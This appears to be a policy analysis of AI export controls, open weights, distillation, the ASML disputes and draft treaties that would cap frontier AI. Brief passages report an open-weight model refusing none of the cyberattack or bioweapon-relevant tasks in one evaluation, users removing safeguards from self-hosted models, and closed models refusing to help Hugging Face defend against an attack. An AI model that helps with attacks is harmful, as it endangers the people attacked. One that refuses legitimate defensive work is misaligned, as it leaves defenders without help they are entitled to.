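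Computing power for one large run doesn't seem to be the obstacle. The memo counts 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025. In 90 days these could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Nesov's working figure of 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5. The actual stock is probably much larger, because the count covers only clusters in Epoch AI's survey. The European Union also plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip matched an H100, the five together could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about two months.

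Staying at the frontier is much more expensive than reaching it once. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. At the 2028 price, European commitments of just over €20 billion would buy roughly one such cluster. The projections simply extend past growth rates, and Abecassis and colleagues advise caution about them in their memo.

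The memo's evidence on talent is weaker. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes anyone born in, say, France who has spent a career in California. A much-cited academic may also never have managed a large training run. Abecassis and colleagues think an inspiring project could "call home" many of these researchers, but nobody has tried this at such a scale.

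A US–China pause would remove the partnership's biggest difficulty, the moving frontier, and a few years of work might then be enough to catch up. The pause could also make the project more attractive, since its members would have a chance to overtake both countries. But the memo's argument depends on continued access to American chips, and the US government could withhold new ones.

Scher and colleagues' "couple of years" is therefore best read as a guess about how long governments would take to agree, hire people and reproduce unpublished methods. A project with strong political support that started from an open-weight model could be faster. If its members couldn't agree on who would host the main site or lead the project, it could take far longer or never start. To prevent such a project, the coalition would need to recruit only those of its possible members without which the rest would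 lack the chips or the people.

### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, these national differences immediately shrink for using AI, as opposed to building it. A country with no developer of its own can run Kimi K3.1 Pro if it has enough chips, which puts it about three months behind on Raschka's measure.

No state can reverse the release of a model's weights. A government can order a website in its territory to remove the files, or forbid local companies to use them, but it can't find and erase copies on private drives in other countries. The developer can't switch those copies off either, because they work without its servers. Users who host an open-weight model themselves can also get around its safeguards, according to NIST (2026), and those safeguards may already be weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*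 reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or dual-use biology tasks in one evaluation.

Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Open weights also help defenders. When attackers hit Hugging Face, closed models refused to help it respond, so it used a GLM model instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

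Chips still limit who can run the largest models. The weights of Kimi K3 are about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 AI chips for serving it, though other software can load it on eight of Nvidia's newest chips. The best open model that fits on one chip scores 23 points lower than the best overall on the index Mozilla uses. A coalition that monitored chip clusters could therefore keep some control over a published model, but only for a while. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year.

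Controls cannot, in effect, limit outsiders to models less capable than the best one already published. To keep that level from rising, a coalition has to act before the next release, and it must include both leading powers. China's participation matters most because nearly all the largest and best open-weight models are Chinese, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk in @IT. But if Chinese companies alone had kept their weights private, outsiders could have used Amazon's Ergo and would have been only 84 days further behind.

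Some developers are already becoming more cautious. RedMonk finds that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety. Moonshot made its licence stricter between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in stages to manage the risk of cyberattacks. A delay gives a government time to intervene, but a stricter licence does little to stop a state or a criminal who already has the files.

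### Distillation

Developers that are behind can also learn from closed models through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. This saves them much of the cost of collecting expert examples and finding out which kinds of answer work. They still have to pre-train a capable model, and they can copy only what the stronger model's users can see.

If Chinese progress depended mainly on distillation, an American pause would last longer than the lag suggests, because Chinese developers could approach the frontier but would have little to copy beyond it. The White House evidently thinks distillation matters. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, it stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models without permission, and hinted at sanctions and at banning American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's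 chief executive published an open letter against restrictions on open models, and by the end of that week it had 235 signatories, including Google and OpenAI.

The technical evidence suggests that training on American models' answers played a smaller role. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes Kimi K3 as the result of scaling up known ingredients such as data, algorithms and training environments. It estimates that the model cut the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out, which left little time to collect answers, train on them and prepare a release. This timing also suggests that Moonshot didn't depend on the latest American model, though it could still have learned from older ones.

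Ideas also spread between developers without distillation. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1. Knowing that the approach worked probably helped DeepSeek a great deal, and no control on access to o1 could have kept that secret.

Preventing distillation depends more on American companies than on foreign governments, because the companies decide who gets an account and can watch for suspicious use. But their legal position is weak. According to RedMonk, it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, so developers complain of broken terms of service instead. A Chinese company that uses accounts in a third country has little to fear from such a complaint unless that country helps enforce it.

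### China's draft technology controls

China has begun to write its own model controls. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, for instance by installing it in a foreign data centre, but not to let foreigners use the model through a website, app or programming interface.

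The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it wouldn't affect the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. ChinaTalk reports that exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until the final list takes effect.

The draft does little to hold frontier AI below a limit, because it restricts only what leaves the country and a developer could still train a model of any size at home. The ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable, though it gives preventing misuse as one of its aims. If Beijing later wanted to keep a dangerous model private, whether for its own reasons or under an agreement with Washington, the simplified licences would already give it a procedure for stopping the release.

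### Whether followers would keep improving

How long a pause lasts depends as much on the followers' speed as on their lag, and nobody has observed how fast followers move once the leaders have stopped. ChinaTalk argues that followers benefit from methods the leaders have proven, which suggests that they would slow down. They would also have less money for experiments than the leaders have. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

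An American pause would help Chinese developers earn more. RedMonk cites figures showing that Chinese models handle 63% of companies' usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, up from 4.5% in early 2025, though most of the revenue there has gone to closed models. If American companies could no longer improve their products, more customers would have a reason to pay for Chinese ones. Beijing is also supporting developers, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. Kimi K3 suggests that Moonshot can make progress by scaling up familiar methods, which doesn't require a leader to follow.

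Chinese developers would probably reach the current American frontier almost as fast as before, because they could still study and distil the existing models. Beyond it, they would have to find out for themselves what works, with less computing power, and could plausibly move at half speed or slower. An American pause at today's frontier might then last four to eight months before Chinese developers caught up. A limit set six months of American progress above the frontier could take them another year or more to pass, although American companies would spend part of that time reaching the limit themselves.

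## What the record of export controls shows

Judging by market share, the Netherlands should be one of the most powerful states in the chip trade. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and dominates the market for the best of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Japan and South Korea also look strong. Governments have fought over chip controls since 2019, so we can check whether these states could use their positions to get what they wanted, and whether the controls would have worked without them.

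### ASML's machines, 2022 to 2024

The Dutch have kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The later dispute was over DUV immersion machines, which can make chips down to about 7 nanometres. Japan's Nikon is ASML's only competitor in these machines.

*Challenges to Chokepoints* describes the negotiations in detail, based partly on interviews. It is by Dylan, who uses only a first name and previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment. This put American toolmakers, especially Lam Research, at a disadvantage because their foreign competitors could keep selling to China. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge, presented the sacrifice to allies as a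 "down payment". The restrictions also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV.

President Biden discussed DUV machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023. Later that month Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached an unpublished understanding with the Dutch. The table shows the controls before and after that understanding. "Overlay" measures how precisely a machine lines up a new pattern with the one beneath it, and a lower figure means greater precision.

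| Date | Control | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US export controls | 11 types of American equipment |
| June 2023 | Dutch licensing | ASML's best DUV immersion machines (overlay up to 1.5 nanometres) |
| October 2023 | US zero de minimis rule | Older ASML models (overlay of 1.5 to 2.4 nanometres) going to advanced chip factories |
| September 2024 | Dutch licensing | The same older models |
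| December 2024 | US foreign direct product rules | ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

A de minimis rule sets how much American content a foreign product can have before it needs an American licence. For exports to China, the threshold is usually 25% of the product's value. The October 2023 rule set it at zero for some machines that ASML builds in the Netherlands, so a single controlled American part was enough to give Washington authority over them. When the Dutch government adopted the same restriction eleven months later, the American rule stopped applying to those machines, and ASML went back to asking its own government for licences.

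ASML sold heavily to China in the meantime. In September 2023 the Dutch government issued licences that let it keep shipping restricted machines until January 2024. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of its DUV immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, confronted ASML's chief executive that November, and in January 2024 the Dutch revoked the licences for two of the best models.

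The United States clearly needed controls on ASML's machines, since its own restrictions of October 2022 did nothing to stop China from buying them. But the delay in 2023 may have mattered less than the machines the rules left out. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340, so more than half arrived after the first Dutch controls. Most of those were presumably models that ASML could still sell to factories making older chips, and a factory can later use such a machine for other purposes.

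### Whether ASML gave the Dutch leverage

During the talks, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that Washington couldn't simply impose its wishes, "because the Americans need us too". Dylan set out to test this by interviewing senior former American and Dutch officials involved in the negotiations and coding their answers. ASML was meant to be a case where a middle power was especially likely to have influence. If even a monopoly that nobody can replace gives a middle power no influence over Washington, weaker chokepoints are unlikely to give it any.

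The interviews supported the view that the Netherlands would not have acted when it did without American pressure. One former American official said the Dutch acted "because the United States was forcing them to". Some apparent Dutch successes also look smaller given the circumstances. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the months between the understanding and the Dutch controls are weaker evidence that the Dutch won time. The United States would not have made its "down payment" in October 2022 unless it had expected those controls to hurt Chinese chip production anyway.

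The Americans could have used the foreign direct product rule, which one official called a "pistol on the table", from the start. Former officials said they held back mainly because they valued alliances, though they also mentioned a fear that allies would design American parts out of their products. None cited the risk of Dutch retaliation. In hindsight, several thought they should have moved faster or pushed harder.

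Dylan concludes that a middle power gets leverage from a chokepoint only if the leading power can't easily replace the asset, losing it would hurt the leading power more than the middle power, and the middle power can withstand escalation long enough to matter. The Netherlands meets only the first condition. ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and their light source comes from San Diego. If the Dutch stopped deliveries, they could hurt the United States badly, but they would also wreck ASML's business, and Washington could then retaliate through finance or security.

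The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Dylan's post previews a longer paper, and its text doesn't give the number of interviewees. Former officials have reasons to remember their decisions as principled, and few would volunteer that they had worried about how the Dutch might respond. The Dutch also never threatened to withhold anything, so nobody knows how Washington would have reacted. ASML is a most likely case for this kind of influence only in being hard to replace. Its heavy dependence on American parts may make it one of the least likely companies to give its government influence over the United States specifically. A supplier with fewer American components might give its government more.

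A state can have little leverage and still be indispensable. The Dutch could not change American policy much, yet the policy would have failed if ASML had kept selling its best machines. Dutch consent was less important because the United States had another way to stop the sales.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

BIS starts by naming the goods it wants to control and the destinations or companies it wants to keep them from. It might name lithography machines and Chinese factories that make advanced chips.

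American controls cover a foreign-made machine only if it has a link to the United States. The machine has that link if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. In December 2024, BIS widened the rule for some chipmaking tools, which now qualify if they contain a chip made in either of these ways. Nearly all chips are designed or made with American software or equipment, so hardly any modern machine lacks this link.

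If a machine has the link and is going to a named destination, the seller needs an American licence, even to ship it from the Netherlands to China, and BIS can refuse to grant one. A seller that ships anyway risks fines, prosecution and the loss of American parts and software. In the model of coercive power by Clayton and colleagues, a company complies when that loss would exceed what it gains from the sale. ASML would clearly lose more than it gained. It expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*), while its whole EUV business depends on the light source from San Diego.

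None of these steps requires Dutch agreement, but several things a coalition wants still depend on Dutch help, most importantly limits on servicing. American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that without ASML's maintenance, the share of working chips at Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Washington can forbid service visits, but it would rely on ASML's records and Dutch officials to learn whether engineers had made them.

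Customs checks and inspections also depend on an ally's cooperation. Dutch officers monitor what leaves Dutch ports, and American investigators need permission to search a Dutch warehouse. Bosch shipped goods to Huawei for four years before reporting it. An ally that feels coerced may obey the rule but put little effort into catching violators.

But an ally can benefit from being coerced. Dylan points out that the October 2023 rule gave the Dutch some protection from Chinese retaliation, because they could tell Beijing that the Americans had forced them. A coalition may therefore get quiet cooperation from a government that objects in public.

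### The Cold War precedent

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods without a treaty, any member could block an exception, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to compel its allies instead. To delay a Soviet gas pipeline, it extended American export controls to European subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany supported their companies in fulfilling the pipeline contracts, and Reagan lifted the controls in November. Extraterritorial rules have worked better on ASML, but no government has yet told the company to defy them.

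CoCom also showed how much damage one member's poor enforcement can do. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that used Norwegian controllers and could make quieter submarine propellers. The United States learned of the sale only years later, and the Soviet Union kept the machines even though the companies were punished.

Today's coalition has a harder task in one respect. China is a major customer for Western technology and the main source of several minerals, whereas the Soviet Union bought little Western technology and had much less to withhold in return.

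### Japan and South Korea

Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding with the United States, and in July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The coalition needed Japan because Chinese factories could otherwise have bought DUV immersion machines from Nikon, though Nikon would have struggled to match ASML's volume.

South Korea did not adopt matching controls, and the United States largely dealt with South Korean companies directly. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China and used a foreign direct product rule to cover memory made abroad, including by Samsung and SK Hynix. A new rule on chipmaking tools exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but not from South Korea.

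All three countries ended up with restrictions Washington wanted. By agreeing, the Netherlands and Japan kept the right to issue their own licences and gained some influence over timing. South Korea's case suggests that Dutch and Japanese companies would not have stayed free to sell if their governments had refused.

Washington did make one concession to South Korea. It has let Samsung and SK Hynix keep bringing American equipment into their large memory factories in China, first under open-ended authorisations and from 2026 under annual licences. This may reflect the regard for allies that Dylan's interviewees described, or simply a wish to avoid a memory shortage.

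Compulsion did not stop Chinese companies from stockpiling memory before the controls began, and it probably hasn't stopped smuggling since. Threatening a manufacturer doesn't stop a distributor from reselling its memory, but South Korean customs officers and prosecutors might.

South Korean companies also face pressure from China. *Chained to China*, a report by USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, says that Beijing warned South Korean makers of batteries, transformers and other electronics that they could face penalties if they broke China's mineral export controls. South Korean companies can expect more such threats as their government works more closely with the United States.

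### China's rare-earth controls

China is the best example of a supplier that did influence US policy. The USCC traces China's methods to 2010, when it informally stopped exporting rare earths to Japan after a collision between ships near disputed islands. Japan, which got over 90% of its rare earths from China at the time, soon released the Chinese captain it was holding. But Beijing learned from smuggling how little control it had over its exporters. By 2016 it had reduced more than 100 rare-earth producers to six, and in 2020 it passed an export control law that in many ways resembles the American system.

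In April 2025, China retaliated against American tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The United States responded in late May by cutting off sales to China of chip design software, a chokepoint it controls. Within about six weeks it allowed the sales again in return for China approving rare-earth exports, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA.

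A second round began on 29 September, when BIS issued its affiliates rule. The rule extended the restrictions on a blacklisted company to any foreign company it owned at least half of. Without it, a restricted firm can buy through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on the technology for processing them. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export products that got more than 0.1% of their value from Chinese rare earths. China would have reviewed supplies for advanced chips case by case.

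After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and China suspended the October controls in return, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. The suspension began on 10 November, so the rule had lasted six weeks. The United States also cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) overstates China's side of the deal by calling it the "de facto removal" of the mineral controls China has imposed since 2023. China still requires licences for the seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China has only suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to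 the United States, and still forbids sales to the American military. The truce now runs to 10 January 2027 and the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January, so Beijing can renew the threat at short notice.

China meets all three of Dylan's conditions. It refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024, and for many uses there is no good substitute. Lost exports cost China less than a magnet shortage costs foreign makers of cars and weapons. China also withstood the loss of American chip software long enough to bargain for renewed access.

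China's gains were limited, however. Washington dropped its newest measures but kept the older controls on advanced chips, memory and chipmaking tools. China may have had more success in preventing new controls. ChinaTalk notes that BIS updated its chip rules every year from 2022 until December 2024 and then stopped. Trump's preference for trade deals could explain much of that pause, which ended in November 2026 with the rule on remote access. The pause is therefore only suggestive evidence that Beijing deterred him.

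China's leverage will probably last longer than most capability limits. Fifteen years after the 2010 embargo, Japan still got 60% of its rare earths from China. A new mine takes an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to production, according to the USCC. The Pentagon has guaranteed one American producer $110 a kilogram for two important rare earths, compared with a Chinese price of $88 in August 2025. That should speed up investment, but American factories will remain exposed for years.

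This is more worrying for a denial coalition than Dutch reluctance, which the United States can overcome by compelling the Netherlands. No other member can compel the United States to maintain its controls when China threatens American factories.

### The Nexperia dispute

The Netherlands came under similar pressure in the same weeks. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips used in cars and other products. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law to gain control over Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of its chips, and carmakers warned that they might have to stop production.

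The White House fact sheet lists a Chinese promise to let this trade resume. Relief for European carmakers therefore came at least partly from a deal between the United States and China. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

These chips have nothing to do with frontier AI, but the dispute shows that a state that joins a coalition risks Chinese retaliation against an industry unconnected with the control. Market shares don't capture that risk. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines gave the Dutch government little leverage because it was already withholding them from China. It could have threatened to stop the servicing of DUV machines, but that would have hurt ASML as well.

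### H200 sales and China's reluctance to buy

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The decision followed his talks with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, so it is hard to say how much of the decision was a concession to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions BIS added in January. Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the chips faced a 25% tariff when they passed through the country.

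Washington approved ten buyers, but Beijing then restricted imports. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An earlier report in The Information suggested that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted companies to run the models on Chinese chips.

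An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100 but has more and faster memory. The chips in Hong Kong could therefore supply almost enough computing power for two simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^27 FLOP each. A company with 10,000 of them would need more than nine months for one run of 10^26 FLOP.

In this episode Beijing, and no longer American policy, kept the chips from Chinese developers. It wanted to reduce dependence on American technology and create demand for Huawei and its domestic rivals. This was expensive for Chinese companies. By late October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, around three times as much as a year earlier.

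The supply of H200s to China could suddenly fall or rise. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them to China and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing could let in the chips already in Hong Kong at any time, and no American licence decision would stop it.

The stockpile also gives some reason for hope about mutual restraint. A government that can hold 600,000 chips at an internal border, against the wishes of its largest technology companies, has much of the administrative control it would need to carry out an agreement on compute. Its control isn't complete, since small quantities of H200s have reached the mainland by indirect routes.

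### The bills in Congress

Congress is now trying to pass bills that would limit the president's freedom to relax chip controls. They had stalled for more than a year but gained support in November 2026, after media reports linked Huang to a suspected Chinese spy. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval the bills needed agreed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

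The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and includes provisions against remote access. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a tracking or inventory system for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking machines, would put the most pressure on allies.

None of these measures had become law by 5 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one is a good bill to attach them to, but Congress still had to vote on the final text and send it to Trump. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* raises the possibility of a showdown, because the measures conflict with Trump's truce with Xi. If they fail, the new Congress will probably take them up in 2027.

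Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the MATCH Act as it stood in spring 2026. The act would ban sales of DUV immersion machines to anyone in China and put five Chinese companies, including SMIC, CXMT and Huawei, under much stricter licensing. The Senate version would let the government extend the allies' 150-day deadline by up to 90 days. After that, the United States would impose the controls itself through the foreign direct product rule.

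According to ChinaTalk, the Act would make it almost impossible for a future president to relax existing controls alone. That would address the weakness that the rare-earth settlement exposed, at least for machines. It would also leave American negotiators with less to offer the next time China restricted minerals, so a confrontation could last longer and harm both sides more.

The Dutch have campaigned openly against the bill. Their foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing in November that the aim was to make sure it did not pass. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called unilateral measures unacceptable, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, spoke of coercion, according to UA.News' *EU criticizes US bill on control of European chip exports*. The Greek financial newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, citing Politico, reports that European officials who complained to the White House were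 told the bill was Congress's idea. Japan raised its concerns more quietly and came away thinking the sponsors might soften some of the broader provisions.

So far the lobbying has produced one visible change. Eastland reports that ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned such servicing. The concession is small if officials refuse most applications, and the toolmakers may have done more than their governments to win it.

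Waiting for allies gives China time to add more DUV machines. It has added at least five a month since the end of 2023. At that pace it would add 40 during the full 240 days, or about 85 if ASML sent China every immersion machine it made. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have already stored enough machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would do little before the end of the decade.

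Cutting off service would reduce China's production sooner, but it could also help China replace ASML later. A lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times expects the abandoned machines to pass to Aishengna, the Chinese toolmaker, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. If that happened, cutting off service might still suit a coalition trying to hold a limit for two years, but it would be a poor choice for one that needed to hold it for ten.

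If the Act passes, the Dutch government will have to choose between writing matching controls and letting the United States license its most important company's exports. It faced a similar choice after October 2023 and eventually wrote its own controls. It will probably do so again, though it may be less willing to check what Chinese customers do with the machines they already have.

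## Draft agreements and simulated coalitions

No governments have agreed on a limit for frontier AI, but researchers have drafted agreements that would impose one. The drafts differ widely on which states would start the agreement. One needs only the United States and China, another begins without either, and others begin with the countries that supply the chips.

### A council of two

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 puts the United States and China in charge. They are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which acts only when both agree, and either can veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A Brazilian university training a medium-sized model would therefore normally have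 to satisfy both governments.

Most frontier development takes place in these two countries, so Scher and colleagues consider both essential. They expect the pair to attract nearly every other state, and they keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Other powerful states could join the council later.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, uses much of the same wording but spreads power more widely, across a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the treaty's members elect the other ten. A majority can order a challenge inspection, which gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. If all 15 vote, eight of them can send inspectors to an American or Chinese data centre against its government's wishes. By the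 Shapley-Shubik index, the United States and China each have 1/15 of the voting power on this council and 1/2 on the council of two.

The larger council reflects diplomatic rank more than control over AI. Russia gets a permanent seat although it controls no stage of the chip supply chain, while South Korea and the Netherlands would have to be elected to theirs. The United States and China also seem unlikely to accept one vote each in fifteen.

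The council of two is more realistic, but it can order a challenge inspection only if both members agree, so the two states best able to break the limit can each block an inspection of their own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both countries everything the technical body learns and letting them gather their own intelligence. But if American intelligence found a hidden Chinese data centre and China blocked the inspection, the United States could only negotiate, withdraw, or turn to sanctions, sabotage or force.

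Taiwan needs separate treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing would not accept it as an ordinary member. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could open TSMC's factories to inspectors without settling Taiwan's status. However, it would matter far more than the nuclear one, and Beijing might object if it gave Taiwan a visible role in running the AI treaty.

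### Outsiders to a US–China treaty

A treaty led by two states still has to deal with all the others. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the draft by Scher and colleagues, concedes that a single project outside the treaty could cancel out everyone else's restraint. Outsiders can also do damage without building a dangerous model, by hosting secret research for a member, hiring away its best researchers, or selling cheaper AI services because they avoid compliance costs. Members have to pay to monitor all these outsiders, which is a particular burden for small countries thinking of joining early.

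The team mainly proposes to deny outsiders chips. It names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key members alongside the United States and China, and argues that no outside country could make leading AI chips if China, the United States and their close allies all took part. Members would also inspect their own large clusters so that outsiders couldn't rent them for forbidden work.

The treaty would reward countries for joining by giving them access to the coalition's computing power, and the founders would pay for much of the early monitoring. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. A country that moved towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware. The treaty would also forbid members' citizens from helping a superintelligence project anywhere in the world, and those who did would risk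 arrest.

Denying chips to outsiders works well against new chips but poorly against those already in place. The team expects outsiders' stocks to shrink as chips break and become obsolete. But obsolete chips still work, and a government that wants one forbidden model doesn't need competitive hardware. About 320 H100s can exceed the draft's limit in 90 days, and many countries have more than that. The limit is set low to leave a margin for better algorithms, but this also means the coalition has to persuade or coerce far more states.

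A limit of 10^27 FLOP would leave far fewer outsiders to manage, but it would also allow much more capable models. Scher and colleagues prefer the low limit because nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

### Starting without either superpower

Middle powers might not want to wait for the United States and China to agree. They can't match either country's AI projects, and allying with one means trusting it to respect their sovereignty once it has won. One proposal would therefore have middle powers form their own binding agreement, which would take effect when its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population.

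Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If a country crossed an agreed line in AI research, all members would impose the same penalty at once, so that it couldn't retaliate against just one of them. The penalties would range from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation, and the agreement would recognise a right of self-defence in extreme cases. The hope is that one superpower would eventually join to weaken the other, leaving the last holdout isolated.

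The 20% rule doesn't measure control over chip production. By rough 2025 figures, Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Indonesia, Italy, Mexico, Spain and the United Kingdom have about 22% of world GDP and 29% of world population. They could bring the agreement into effect, although none controls a major stage of chip production. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could together stop sales of EUV machines, about four-fifths of high-bandwidth memory and nearly all leading-edge chip fabrication outside the United States. But they have only about 11% of world GDP and under 4% of world population, so they would fail both tests.

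The rule measures market power. A ban on American AI services costs American companies more if the countries imposing it have more customers, and GDP is a reasonable guide to that. A coalition that also wants to withhold chips needs another condition, such as requiring its members to supply most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

Even if every supplier outside the two superpowers joined, the coalition couldn't enforce the limit by withholding chips, because the United States and China already have far more than they need to exceed it. An embargo would slow the growth of their computing power, and that loss might matter a good deal to a superpower that was already undecided. A superpower that expected superintelligence within a few years might accept enormous losses to reach it.

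Holding the coalition together would be just as hard. Brookings points out that middle powers can't come close to US spending on AI, and that Washington can cut off access to models as well as chips. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. The United States could offer exemptions from such orders to countries that left the coalition. The proposers admit that their first version doesn't address such pressure on individual members, and suggest heavy penalties for leaving.

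Forethought recommends nearly the opposite, that liberal democracies such as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the UK should help the United States beat China and use its dependence on them to bargain for a share of the benefits. This plan fits the suppliers' positions better than the 20% rule does. But the Dutch experience suggests that being needed doesn't guarantee much influence in Washington, and the middle powers would lose what influence they had once the race was over. The plan would also speed up the leading developers instead of restraining them.

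### Agreements among suppliers and allies

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would use access to chips as the incentive to join and would develop in four phases. Members would give each advanced chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry, then record every change of custody and carry out random audits. Later they would add security features to the chips. Finally, they would use the agreement to back up an international AI agency's inspections, and only countries that complied with the agency's rules could import the best chips.

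The agreement could start with very few states, because only the sellers need to take part. The United States and South Korea could enforce it through their control of high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's participation would give them a second way. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes. The network's members would be best placed to write the rules, but they are not quite the same states that are needed to enforce them. When he wrote in 2024, the network included the United States, South Korea, Japan and several European countries but not Taiwan, and the Netherlands took part only through the EU.

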